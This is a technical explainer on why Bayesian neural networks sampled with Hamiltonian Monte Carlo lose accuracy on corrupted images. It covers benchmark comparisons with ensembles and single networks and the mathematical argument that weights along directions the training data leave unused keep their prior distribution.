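The HMC row compares HMC with itself. As Sharma and colleagues explain, Izmailov and colleagues measured how often one chain agreed with the average of the other two. This test is easier than requiring all three chains to match, which is why it gives 94% on clean images, while Sharma and colleagues found 90% with the stricter test. The HMC row is also a practical ceiling for other methods, which shouldn't be expected to match HMC better than its own chains match each other.

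The ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, even though SGLD is designed to sample from the posterior and the ensemble is not. In Izmailov and colleagues' table, the total variation from HMC on clean CIFAR-10 images is 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, so SGLD is slightly closer. Their text says the ensemble is closer, which contradicts the table, but the difference is too small to matter much. Both are clearly closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference is.

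They also tested stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), which adds momentum to SGLD but still uses minibatches and omits the accept-or-reject step. One version used a cyclical learning rate, repeatedly taking large steps to leave a region and then small steps to sample the next. It came closest to HMC, with 92.7% agreement on clean images and 80.9% on corrupted ones, and it matched HMC's accuracy on clean images. Another version, which also rescaled the steps for different weights, was about two points less accurate on clean images. All SGHMC versions were more accurate than HMC on corrupted images.

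Close agreement with HMC therefore does not indicate that a method performs well on corrupted images. SGLD was the most accurate method in the table on these images, yet it chose a different label from HMC on 22% of them. The single network was about as accurate as HMC on corrupted images, but the two disagreed on 28% of them, so they often failed on different images.

### Are HMC samples more diverse?

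Functional diversity may be what sets HMC apart. Izmailov and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that HMC samples differ more from each other than ensemble members do. First, HMC's averaged predictions have higher entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$, is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when every label is equally likely. Second, the predicted probability of a class for the same test image can range from almost 0 in one HMC sample to almost 1 in another.

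*On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) explains that higher entropy does not prove greater diversity, because an average prediction can be uncertain either when confident networks disagree or when all the networks are unsure. Suppose one network is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog. Their average is 50% for each. Two networks that both give 50% for each have the same average and entropy, but they do not disagree. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their average distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for the first pair and zero for the second.

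The swings between 0 and 1 are real disagreement, but a few examples can't show how common it is across the test set or whether ensemble members disagree less on the same images.

A direct test of diversity would compare pairs of networks. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) uses the share of test inputs on which two networks choose different labels, averaged over all pairs and divided by the networks' error rate. The division is needed because less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can differ on at most 20% of the inputs, whereas two that are each 70% accurate can differ on up to 60%. Without this correction, a method could look diverse on corrupted images merely because its networks make many mistakes.

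No published study appears to report this score for full-batch HMC samples and ensemble members on CIFAR-10 or its corrupted version. The calculation would be cheap, since the HMC samples are public. The available measurements each cover part of the question:

- *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measured pairwise disagreement among four small networks trained on MNIST. Deep ensemble members disagreed substantially on ordinary, shifted and unfamiliar inputs, while the members of BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method in which the networks share most of their weights, hardly disagreed at all. The experiment did not include HMC.
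- *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) compared ensembles with SGHMC for outlining parts of the heart in MRI scans. Samples from a single SGHMC run were slightly less diverse than the ensemble, but samples from several runs were more diverse. These were minibatch samplers, so the result may not carry over to full-batch HMC.
- *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) used HMC as the reference on small regression problems. On one of them, every other method except SGHMC had a lower predictive variance than HMC, and ensembles were among the methods tested. Most of these narrower predictions had a log-likelihood as good as HMC's or better.

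The disagreement that Sharma and colleagues found between HMC chains does not settle the matter either, because they compared each chain's averaged predictions, which do not show how the samples within a chain differ.

The HMC samples are plausibly more diverse, given the swings in individual predictions and the wider predictions on the small regression problem. But nobody has established how much more diverse they are on corrupted images. The MRI result also suggests that diversity depends on how many separate regions a sampler reaches. Samples from three HMC chains could vary widely within each region and still miss differences that would appear among 50 independently trained networks.

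### Detecting unfamiliar images

HMC did better than the ensemble at recognising images that belonged to none of the training classes. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by running their CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers from SVHN and checking whether the predictions were less confident than those for CIFAR-10 images.

The metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On the house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, while methods designed for detection did considerably better than either. HMC and the ensemble were much closer on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes.

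The same spread of predictions can help with detection and hurt accuracy. Imagine ten networks from each method, each of which puts all its probability on one label:

| Image | Ensemble | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 10 cat | 10 cat |
| Unusual but clean cat | 6 cat, 4 dog | 6 cat, 4 dog |
| Cat in fog | 6 cat, 4 dog | 3 cat, 4 dog, 3 frog |
| House number | 6 ship, 4 truck | 3 ship, 4 truck, 3 frog |

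The ensemble gives its leading label 60% on both the unusual cat and the house number, so its confidence cannot distinguish them. HMC's confidence can, because its leading label gets only 40% on the house number. But HMC misclassifies the cat in fog, which the ensemble classifies correctly. Detecting unfamiliar images only requires confidence to drop on them, so a model can do this well and still misclassify a corrupted image because the correct label is no longer in the lead.

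Higher entropy cannot by itself explain the losses on CIFAR-10-C, because a prediction can be spread across several labels and still be correct. If four of the HMC networks had chosen "cat" and three "dog", HMC would have been right about the foggy image with the same 40% confidence. The extra disagreement lowers accuracy only when it takes enough probability away from the correct label for another label to overtake it.

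In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues reject the defence that BNNs should flag shifted images instead of classifying them. They argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. They also point out that deep ensembles improve on single networks at both detection and classification, so better detection need not reduce accuracy. This reply is fair for mild corruption, but low confidence is more useful under severe corruption, provided the user can act on it, for example by passing the image to a person.

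### Smaller networks and other shifts

The ResNet-20 results came from one architecture and one training set. For the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues tested two smaller networks. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, used on MNIST. The other was a convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared HMC with a single MAP network and an ensemble of ten.

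They also tried two priors, the usual Gaussian and a Laplace. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it favours many very small weights and a few large ones. For each prior they searched over several widths and reported the best, so a careless choice of width does not explain the results.

On MNIST, the fully connected BNN lost little accuracy on clean digits but much more on some corruptions. The figures below are for the Gaussian prior. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 3 and is an addition to the standard MNIST-C corruptions. (Izmailov and colleagues label the clean column of their table "CIFAR-10", but the networks and the accuracies are those for MNIST.)

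| Test images | Single MAP network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

HMC trailed the single network by 27 points under Gaussian noise and by 28 on brightened digits, but the two were nearly level on the stripe corruption. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but did at least as well as HMC on every corruption in the table, and far better on three. With ResNet-20, variational inference was also behind HMC on clean images and ahead on corrupted ones.

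The convolutional network failed even more badly. With the Laplace prior, its accuracy on the brightness and fog corruptions fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%. With the Gaussian prior, it classified 32.7% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise but 90.7% under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Its accuracy depended heavily on the type and strength of the noise.

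Izmailov and colleagues report that BNNs with a Gaussian prior did worse than the single network on every MNIST corruption, at every prior width they tried. The table above slightly contradicts this, since it shows these BNNs ahead by 0.7 points on stripes, but that difference is too small to change the overall picture. BNNs with a Laplace prior did beat the single network on stripes, but under Gaussian noise they did about as poorly as those with a Gaussian prior.

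The BNNs came closest to the other methods on shearing, scaling, rotation and translation, which move or reshape a digit without adding anything to the background. This was clearer for the convolutional BNN than for the fully connected one, which still trailed the single network by eight points on scaled digits. The pattern suggests that the BNNs do worse because of what a corruption adds to the image, since a general weakness on unfamiliar images would not produce it.

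Under the domain shift from MNIST to SVHN, the BNNs' accuracy relative to the other methods depended on the architecture. All the methods performed similarly with the fully connected network, but with the convolutional network, the BNNs were almost 20 points less accurate than both the ensemble and the single network.

On CIFAR-10, the main result of the ResNet-20 study also held for the small convolutional network. BNNs with either prior were more accurate than the ensemble on clean images, but at corruption intensity 4 they were less accurate than even a single network on most of the 18 corruptions, including all four types of noise. Izmailov and colleagues see the same weakness in the ResNet-20 results, where noise and blur caused the most trouble, and they expect their analysis to apply to deeper networks too. The two sets of results do not match exactly, since the most dramatic ResNet-20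 failure was on pixelation, which is neither noise nor blur.

STL-10 was less of a problem for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The BNNs classified its photographs more accurately than the single network did, but much less accurately than the ensemble. So a BNN is not always less accurate than an ordinarily trained network when the images come from a different source.

The probability scores are also more mixed than the accuracies. The small BNNs had better average log-likelihood and calibration error than the single network across the CIFAR-10 corruptions. But they were much worse than the ensemble at high intensities, and worse than the single network on both scores for impulse noise and pixelation at intensity 5. For the larger ResNet-20, HMC's average log-likelihood at intensity 5 was slightly worse than the single network's.

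A BNN can be less accurate than a single network and still have a better log-likelihood because its mistakes are less confident. Suppose a single network is right on 60% of images, giving the correct label a probability of 0.95, and gives it only 0.01 on the rest. Its average log-likelihood is

$$0.6\log 0.95 + 0.4\log 0.01 \approx -1.87$$

Now suppose a BNN is right on only half the images, giving the correct label 0.5 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Its average is

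$$0.5\log 0.5 + 0.5\log 0.2 \approx -1.15$$

The BNN has the better score despite making more mistakes. The single network is the better choice for someone who needs only the most likely label, but the BNN might be better for someone who uses the probabilities to weigh risks. In the actual CIFAR-10 tests, the ensemble would usually have been the best choice for both purposes under heavy corruption.

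Izmailov and colleagues also tested Shift-MNIST, in which ten pixels in each training image reveal the digit's class but the test images lack this clue. A network that learns to rely on the clue will do badly on the test images.

| Network and score | Single MAP network | Deep ensemble | HMC, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, accuracy | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| Fully connected, log-likelihood | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
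| Convolutional, accuracy | 48.6% | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| Convolutional, log-likelihood | −2.21 | −1.04 | −1.33 |

Here the BNNs were more accurate than the single network with both architectures. The fully connected BNN was also more accurate than the ensemble, though its log-likelihood was slightly worse. The convolutional BNN was almost 16 points more accurate than the single network but about 9 points less accurate than the ensemble. Averaging over the posterior can therefore protect against a misleading clue in the training data, even though it fails when noise or brightness changes the background of a digit.

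## The mathematical argument about directions the data leave free

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so the training set contains no information about how bright corners relate to the label. Noise or extra brightness can light these pixels up at test time. Izmailov and colleagues proved that BNNs and ordinary MAP-trained networks then behave differently, because the weights attached to these pixels keep their prior distribution in the BNN posterior, whereas MAP training sets them to zero.

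### Weights behind a dead pixel

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first hidden layer computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i x_i w_i\Big), \qquad \text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$$

where the $x_i$ are pixel values, the $w_i$ are the unit's weights and $b$ is its bias. Suppose pixel $d$ is zero in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues call this a dead pixel. The product $x_d w_d$ is then zero for every training image, whatever the value of $w_d$. No training prediction depends on $w_d$, so the likelihood does not depend on it either.

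Let $w_{\text{rest}}$ stand for all the other weights in the network. If $w_d$ is independent of $w_{\text{rest}}$ under the prior, as it is with the usual Gaussian, Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_d) \times \frac{p(w_{\text{rest}})\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_{\text{rest}})}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant. The fraction does not contain $w_d$, and it integrates to 1, so it is the posterior of the other weights. The remaining factor, $p(w_d)$, is the posterior of $w_d$, and it is identical to the prior. This is Lemma 1 of the study. The size of the training set plays no part in the proof: 60,000 digits with black corners constrain the corner weights no more than six would.

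The MAP solution follows from the same product. The two factors share no weights, so we can maximize each separately, and the zero-mean Gaussian is highest at $w_d = 0$. In ordinary training, the gradient of the data loss with respect to $w_d$ is always zero, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weight towards zero. Without weight decay, it would stay at its random starting value.

The MAP solution sets the dead weights to zero, where the density is highest, but almost no posterior mass lies near that setting. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels and the prior variance is $\alpha^2 = 1/100$, as in the MNIST experiments. The squares of the 100 dead weights leading into one unit then add up to about $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so the vector of these weights has a length close to 1. The chance that its length is below 0.5 in a posterior sample is less than one in ten trillion.

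### What the free weights do to a hidden unit

On a clean digit the free weights have no effect. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3, one of the corruptions in the MNIST tests. The 100 dead pixels add $\sum_d x_d w_d$ to the unit's input. For a given noisy image, this sum varies from one posterior sample to the next as a Gaussian with mean zero and variance

$$\alpha^2 \sum_d x_d^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{100} \times 100 \times 3^2 = 9$$

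The disturbance therefore has a standard deviation of 3, even though a typical weight is about 0.1. This calculation leaves out the noise on the other pixels because that noise also affects the MAP network.

Suppose the rest of the image gives the unit an input of 1. The MAP network has zero weights on the dead pixels, and its unit outputs 1. In a BNN sample the unit outputs $\text{ReLU}(1 + sZ)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $s$ is the size of the disturbance. Its average over the posterior is

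$$\int_{-1/s}^{\infty} (1 + sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \Phi(1/s) + s\,\varphi(1/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. With 100 dead pixels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the disturbance $s$ happens to equal the standard deviation of the noise.

| Disturbance s | MAP output | Average output, linear unit | Average output, ReLU unit | Standard deviation, ReLU unit | Samples in which the ReLU unit outputs 0 |
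|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.51 | 6.18 | 46% |

A linear unit passes on both positive and negative noise, which cancels out on average. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so its average output rises with the amount of noise.

This can change the predicted label. Suppose a network's score for "3" is the output of one hidden unit, and its score for "8" is the sum of the outputs of two others. On a certain image, the live pixels give the first unit an input of 1 and the other two an input of 0. The MAP network scores "3" at 1 and "8" at 0, so it correctly predicts "3". At $s = 3$, the average score rises to 1.76 for "3" and to 2.39 for "8", whose two units average 1.20 each. The disturbances are independent across units because each unit has its own weights. The score for "8" is higher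 in 53% of samples and the score for "3" in 38%, with both at zero in the rest.

### Why linear models keep their accuracy

A model that is linear in its weights also has free directions, but they do not shift its average prediction. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, the MAP weights. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, its average over the posterior equals the prediction at the mean weights, which is the MAP prediction. Izmailov and colleagues note that this holds for every test input, shifted or not, and also for Gaussian process regression.

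If a test input differs from the training data by a vector $v$ along free directions, the variance of the prediction grows by $\alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$, which is again 9 for the 100 noisy pixels. Bayesian averaging should work this way on unfamiliar inputs, keeping the same best guess but with more uncertainty. Averaging over a finite number of samples adds some error to the mean. With 90 samples, the error for the linear unit would typically be about $3/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.3$.

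Linear classifiers are nearly as safe. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) considers a two-class classifier with fixed features and a Gaussian over the weights centred on the MAP solution, and describes its averaged prediction as a "softened" version of the MAP prediction. The averaged classifier is less confident but chooses the same label, because the Gaussian is symmetric. Suppose a positive score favours class A and the MAP score is positive. A disturbance that lowers the score is exactly as likely as one that raises it by the same amount, and the two resulting probabilities for class A average to more than one half. The true posterior is not exactly Gaussian, so labels can change in borderline cases.

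Hidden layers break the symmetry because the ReLU makes a symmetric disturbance asymmetric, and the next layer's weights then multiply the result.

### The limit of a very bright pixel

The formal result for nonlinear networks, Proposition 1, describes what happens as one dead pixel becomes brighter and brighter. Take a network with two hidden layers and set the dead pixel to a value $c > 0$. Let $w_d$ now be the row of weights from that pixel to all the first-layer units, and let $r$ be the input that those units receive from the rest of the image and their biases. ReLU has the property that $\text{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\text{ReLU}(a)$ for positive $c$, so one can pull $c$ out through every layer. The logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into class probabilities, become

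$$c\left[\text{ReLU}\Big(\text{ReLU}\big(w_d + \tfrac{r}{c}\big)W_2 + \tfrac{b_2}{c}\Big)W_3 + \tfrac{b_3}{c}\right]$$

where $W_2$, $b_2$, $W_3$ and $b_3$ are the weights and biases of the later layers. The rest of the image enters only through $r/c$, which vanishes as $c$ grows. The bracket approaches

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(w_d)\,W_2\big)\,W_3$$

which does not depend on the image at all. Multiplying all the logits by $c$ does not change which is largest, so once $c$ is large enough, each posterior sample predicts the class with the largest entry in $z$, whatever digit the image shows.

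The proof requires that the largest entry of $z$ exceed the others by some margin $\varepsilon$, because a near-tie could still have either outcome. It also assumes that the other weights are bounded, which a Gaussian prior does not guarantee. The bound is needed only to find one value of $c$ that is large enough for all samples. The argument still works for any single sample without a tie.

As $c$ grows, each sample puts nearly all its probability on its own fixed class, so the BMA's probability for each class tends to the fraction of samples that favour it. These fractions are the same for every image, so the BNN gives every image the same label. With ten equally common digits, it is right 10% of the time. The MAP network has $w_d = 0$, so the pixel's brightness does not affect its predictions.

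The convolutional BNN with the Laplace prior also scored about 10% on fog and brightness, but the limit does not directly explain this. Those corruptions change every pixel by a moderate amount, whereas the proposition concerns a single pixel whose brightness grows without bound. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that a related theorem has the same restriction, because pixel values in real images are bounded. The ReLU table is a better guide to moderate corruption, and it shows substantial damage at $s = 3$.

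Earlier work had treated this kind of behaviour as an advantage. Scaling up an entire input eventually makes a single ReLU network almost certain of some class, even if the input is meaningless. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that a simple Gaussian approximation to the posterior mitigates this when there are two classes, because the averaged probability tends to a constant below 1. Lower confidence is useful on a meaningless input, but the same disagreement between samples can make the model misclassify a digit with a few bright pixels in the corner.

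### From single pixels to linear dependences

Inputs that are always zero in the training data are rare and easy to remove. Even MNIST's corner pixels may not be zero after preprocessing, which usually subtracts an average brightness and so turns black into a negative constant. A constant input causes much the same problem. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, describe a logistic regression in which one input hardly varies during training. The data can barely distinguish that input's coefficient from the intercept, so the posterior allows both high and low values of the coefficient.

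Proposition 2 covers every case in which all the training inputs satisfy one linear equation, $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$. A dead pixel gives $x_d = 0$, a constant pixel gives $x_d = c_0$, and two pixels that always match give $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Append a constant 1 to each input, so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight, and write $\tilde{x} = (x, 1)$ and $\tilde{c} = (c, -c_0)$, scaled so that $\tilde{c}$ has length 1. The equation becomes $\tilde{c}^\top \tilde{x} = 0$, so every extended training input $\tilde{x}$ is at right angles to $\tilde{c}$.

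The proof rotates the coordinates until $\tilde{c}$ is one of the axes. Let $V$ be a rotation matrix with $\tilde{c}$ as its first column. Since $VV^\top$ is the identity matrix, a unit's input is unchanged:

$$\tilde{x}^\top w = (V^\top \tilde{x})^\top (V^\top w)$$

The first entry of $V^\top \tilde{x}$ is $\tilde{c}^\top \tilde{x}$, which is zero for every training image. This entry is therefore a dead pixel in the new coordinates, and its weight is $\tilde{c}^\top w$. The rotation leaves the prior unchanged, because the density of an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and equal variances depends only on the length of $w$, which rotation preserves. Lemma 1 then implies that the posterior of $\tilde{c}^\top w$ is its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$, and that the MAP solution sets $\tilde{c}^\top w$ to zero.

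For two pixels that always match, the data determine only $w_1 + w_2$ and leave $w_1 - w_2$ free. MAP training makes the two weights equal, while in the posterior $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ keeps its prior distribution. If the pixels differ by 1 in a test image, the unit's input shifts by $(w_1 - w_2)/2$, which has a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.07. This shift is small, but real images contain many such dependences, and noise breaks all of them at once.

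The rotation step requires the Gaussian prior. Independent Laplace priors, for example, change under rotation, although Lemma 1 still holds for a dead pixel. Even under such priors, the likelihood does not depend on $\tilde{c}^\top w$, so the data can affect that combination of weights only through its prior correlation with others. Switching to another standard prior therefore changes the distribution of the disturbance but does not remove it.

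MAP training is robust only to changes along the free direction, and real corruptions seldom move an image exactly that way. Suppose preprocessing gives a black pixel the value −0.4. The free combination is then proportional to $w + 0.4b$. MAP training sets this combination to zero, so $w = -0.4b$. Unless the bias is zero, brightening the pixel changes the MAP prediction slightly. These changes add up when 100 such pixels are brightened together, which may be one reason the single network also did badly on brightened digits, at 50.6%.

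The rotation argument is older than the HMC study. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, adapted it from Neal and Zhang (2006) to prove that a generalised linear model with $k$ weights and only $n < k$ observations has $k - n$ directions in which the posterior variance equals the prior variance. They also trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify points in a plane. Moving its weights a long way along the 500 least determined directions changed no labels, whereas a move about 100 times smaller along the three most determined directions noticeably altered the decision boundary. They concluded that undetermined directions are harmless and contain no additional information about the function.

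Both findings can be true, because the training points varied in both dimensions of the plane and so left the network no unused input for a test point to activate. The network's free directions came from redundancy among the weights, which has little effect on predictions for points similar to the training data. A free direction becomes harmful when test inputs have a component that the training inputs lacked.

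### Directions that vary a little

Real data seldom satisfy a linear equation exactly, but the effect fades gradually as the variation grows. The exact formula is available for linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the inputs are centred and have variance $v$ along some principal direction of the data, then after $n$ observations the weight along that direction has

$$\text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + nv/\sigma^2}$$

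Maddox and colleagues derive the same expression in terms of the eigenvalues of the data matrix. The term $1/\alpha^2$ is the information from the prior, and $nv/\sigma^2$ is the information from the data. At $v = 0$, the posterior variance is $\alpha^2$, as in Lemma 1. The MAP weight is the least-squares estimate multiplied by the data's share of the total information.

The following values are for $n = 60{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\alpha^2 = 1/100$. The last column gives the disturbance from test noise of standard deviation 3 along that one direction.

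| Input variance v | Posterior standard deviation of the weight | As a share of the prior's | MAP weight as a share of the least-squares estimate | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.097 | 97% | 6% | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.079 | 79% | 38% | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 38% | 86% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 4% | almost 100% | 0.01 |

The data and the prior are equally informative when $v = \sigma^2/(n\alpha^2)$, which is about 0.0017 here. When $v$ is well below that, the posterior is nearly the prior and the MAP weight is nearly zero, so the two methods differ almost as much as they do for a dead pixel. The table is for linear regression, so it is only a guide to where the change occurs in a neural network.

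The formula also suggests why BNNs did worse than the single network when both had only 50 training digits. With $n = 50$, the weight along a direction with an input variance of 1 keeps 82% of its prior standard deviation. The 50 images, each with 784 pixels plus a constant 1 for the bias, span at most 50 of 785 dimensions. The data therefore leave at least 735 directions entirely free for each first-layer unit, and ordinary test digits will have components along many of them. Izmailov and colleagues give the same explanation, that with so few images the inputs are constant along some directions in the training set but not in the test set.

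### Image patches and deeper layers

A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of the image, so no weight belongs to a particular pixel. The weight that multiplies a black corner at one position multiplies part of a pen stroke at another. Dead pixels alone therefore do not leave a filter weight free.

Proposition 3 extends the argument from whole images to patches. A convolution applies the same small fully connected layer to every patch, so if every patch of every training image satisfies the same linear equation, the rotation proof applies to the filter weights. For example, if a colour network were trained only on grey photographs, the red, green and blue values would be equal at every pixel. The data would then leave free the filter directions that respond to differences between the colours, and a tinted test image would activate them.

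This is a much stricter condition than the one for whole images. The MNIST network uses filters of 5 by 5 pixels, so all of the roughly 47 million patches from 60,000 digits would have to satisfy one equation in 25 unknowns. Near-dependence is more plausible because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A filter whose weights alternate in sign in a chessboard pattern gives almost no response to a smooth patch, so smooth images provide little information about how strong that pattern should be. The measured filter weights follow the prior along low-variance directions.

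The patch version also predicts which corruptions should be harmless. Moving a digit sideways rearranges its patches but creates almost no new kinds of patch, so it should do little harm to a convolutional BNN's predictions. Independent noise on every pixel adds variation in all 25 directions, including those in which the training patches hardly varied. This matches the benchmark results, where the convolutional BNN did relatively well on moved and rotated digits and badly on Gaussian noise.

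Deeper layers can have the same problem. A dead neuron is a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image. It acts like a dead pixel for the next layer, so its outgoing weights keep their prior distribution, and a corrupted image that activates the neuron sends a random signal to that layer. This is true for given values of the earlier weights, which determine whether the neuron is dead and differ between samples. Izmailov and colleagues expect dead neurons to matter most in very deep networks with many surplus parameters, but did not measure how common these neurons are in the posterior.

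Linear dependences matter because standard layers compute weighted sums. A network that multiplies its inputs is sensitive to multiplicative dependences instead. Izmailov and colleagues analyse the model $f(x, w) = \prod_j x_j^{w_j}$, a simplified version of a unit designed to learn arithmetic. Suppose two inputs are always reciprocals in training, so that their product is 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation, and the rotation argument then shows that the data leave one combination of exponents free. If the corresponding combination of inputs takes the value $c$ instead of 1 at test time, each posterior sample multiplies its prediction by $c$ raised to a random power, and the average factor is $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 (\ln c)^2\big)$. With a prior variance of $\alpha^2 = 1$ and $c = 10$, that is about 14. The MAP solution sets the free exponent to zero, so its factor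 is 1.

### Can correct Bayesian updating lose to a single network?

A common objection is that Bayesian updating is optimal, so a single network can beat it only if something went wrong in the computation. Bayesian updating is indeed optimal, even on shifted inputs, if the true weights $w^*$ are a random draw from the prior and the labels follow $p(y \mid x, w^*)$. The BMA is then exactly the probability, given the training data, that a new input $x$ has label $y$. No other rule can choose the right label more often on average or achieve a better expected log-likelihood. This holds for each $x$ separately, whether or not it resembles the training inputs, so covariate shift alone cannot make the BMA do worse on average than another rule.

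But the guarantee holds on average over true weights drawn from the prior. If the true weights did come from the Gaussian prior, corner pixels would affect digit labels about as strongly as central ones, and brightening a corner might change the correct label from 3 to 8. A network that ignored the corners would then be overconfident.

A regression example shows the difference. The known part of the prediction is 1, the observation noise has variance 1, and 100 noisy dead pixels contribute a term whose variance under the prior is 9. The BMA is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 10, while the MAP prediction has mean 1 and variance 1. Their expected log-likelihoods depend on whether the dead pixels matter in reality:

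| Prediction | Dead pixels matter as much as the prior assumes | Dead pixels do not matter |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | −2.57 | −2.12 |
| MAP | −5.92 | −1.42 |

The BMA is much better if the prior is right, and MAP is better if the pixels are irrelevant, as they are for handwritten digits. This model is linear, so both methods make the same best guess and differ only in their uncertainty. In a ReLU network, a wrong assumption also affects the guess.

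The problem is therefore the prior. The training data contained no evidence about the corners, so conditioning on the data correctly left the prior on their weights unchanged. MAP training uses the same prior and succeeds because the prior peaks at zero, which happens to be the right weight for an irrelevant pixel. If each weight had a Gaussian prior centred on 0.1 instead, the MAP solution would put a weight of 0.1 on all 100 dead pixels, and the same noise would disturb each unit with a standard deviation of 3.

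The posterior fails here because it does not concentrate enough. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the networks do have a robust weight setting, the MAP solution. Bayesian averaging can also fail in a better-known way, when no weight setting describes the data well and the posterior concentrates on a poor one.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt warned about this for other models in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017). In those models, some combinations of parameters stay undetermined however much data arrives, so the prior always influences them. They advise taking particular care to make the prior sensible along those combinations. In a blog post about the paper, *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), Simpson adds that being vague about a direction amounts to assuming that the data will determine it, which he calls a huge assumption. Yet most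 BNNs still use simple Gaussian priors with the same variance in every direction, according to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026).

Slavutsky and Blei attribute the problem to the classical model, in which a new test input does not alter the posterior. They propose a prior that depends on the test inputs, so that uncertainty rises when the inputs are unusual. For a dead pixel, however, the classical average already becomes more uncertain as the pixel brightens, because the free weight multiplies a larger number. The BNN needs information that the pixel is irrelevant, which the brightness of a test image cannot provide.

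Inputs that the training data leave unused can still be relevant. If a hospital trained a model only on patients aged 40, for instance, the MAP solution would treat an 80-year-old much like the others, and the wide uncertainty of the BMA would be more sensible. *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) contrasts two priors that use the training inputs in opposite ways. The prior that Izmailov and colleagues proposed as a remedy shrinks the weights along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. The older Zellner g-prior enlarges them, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. Wang and Aitchison suspect that shrinking suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative, and that enlarging suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales.

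## Experiments that test the explanation on small networks

If free weights cause the failure, a BNN's first-layer weights should look like random draws from the prior in every direction that the training images do not use. Changing a test image in those directions should also reduce the BNN's performance more than that of a MAP-trained network. Izmailov and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST in their follow-up study, using the small networks from their benchmarks.

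### Weights along the principal components

Few unused directions coincide with a single pixel, so the team used principal components. These are perpendicular directions in the space of images, sorted by how much the training images vary along them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, component $p_k$ and its variance $v_k$ satisfy

$$\Sigma\, p_k = v_k\, p_k$$

For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the projection $p_k^\top w$ measures how strongly the unit responds to component $k$. Under the Gaussian prior, this projection has standard deviation $\alpha$ for every component. For components with $v_k$ close to zero, the theory predicts that the projection has the same standard deviation in the posterior, and that MAP training sets the projection to about zero.

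Izmailov and colleagues found both patterns in the fully connected network. On components along which the digits vary little or not at all, the projections of the HMC samples matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP projections were close to zero. They found the same result in the convolutional network using the components of 5-by-5 image patches, which are the inputs to its filters. They repeated the measurement with several prior widths and found the same pattern each time.

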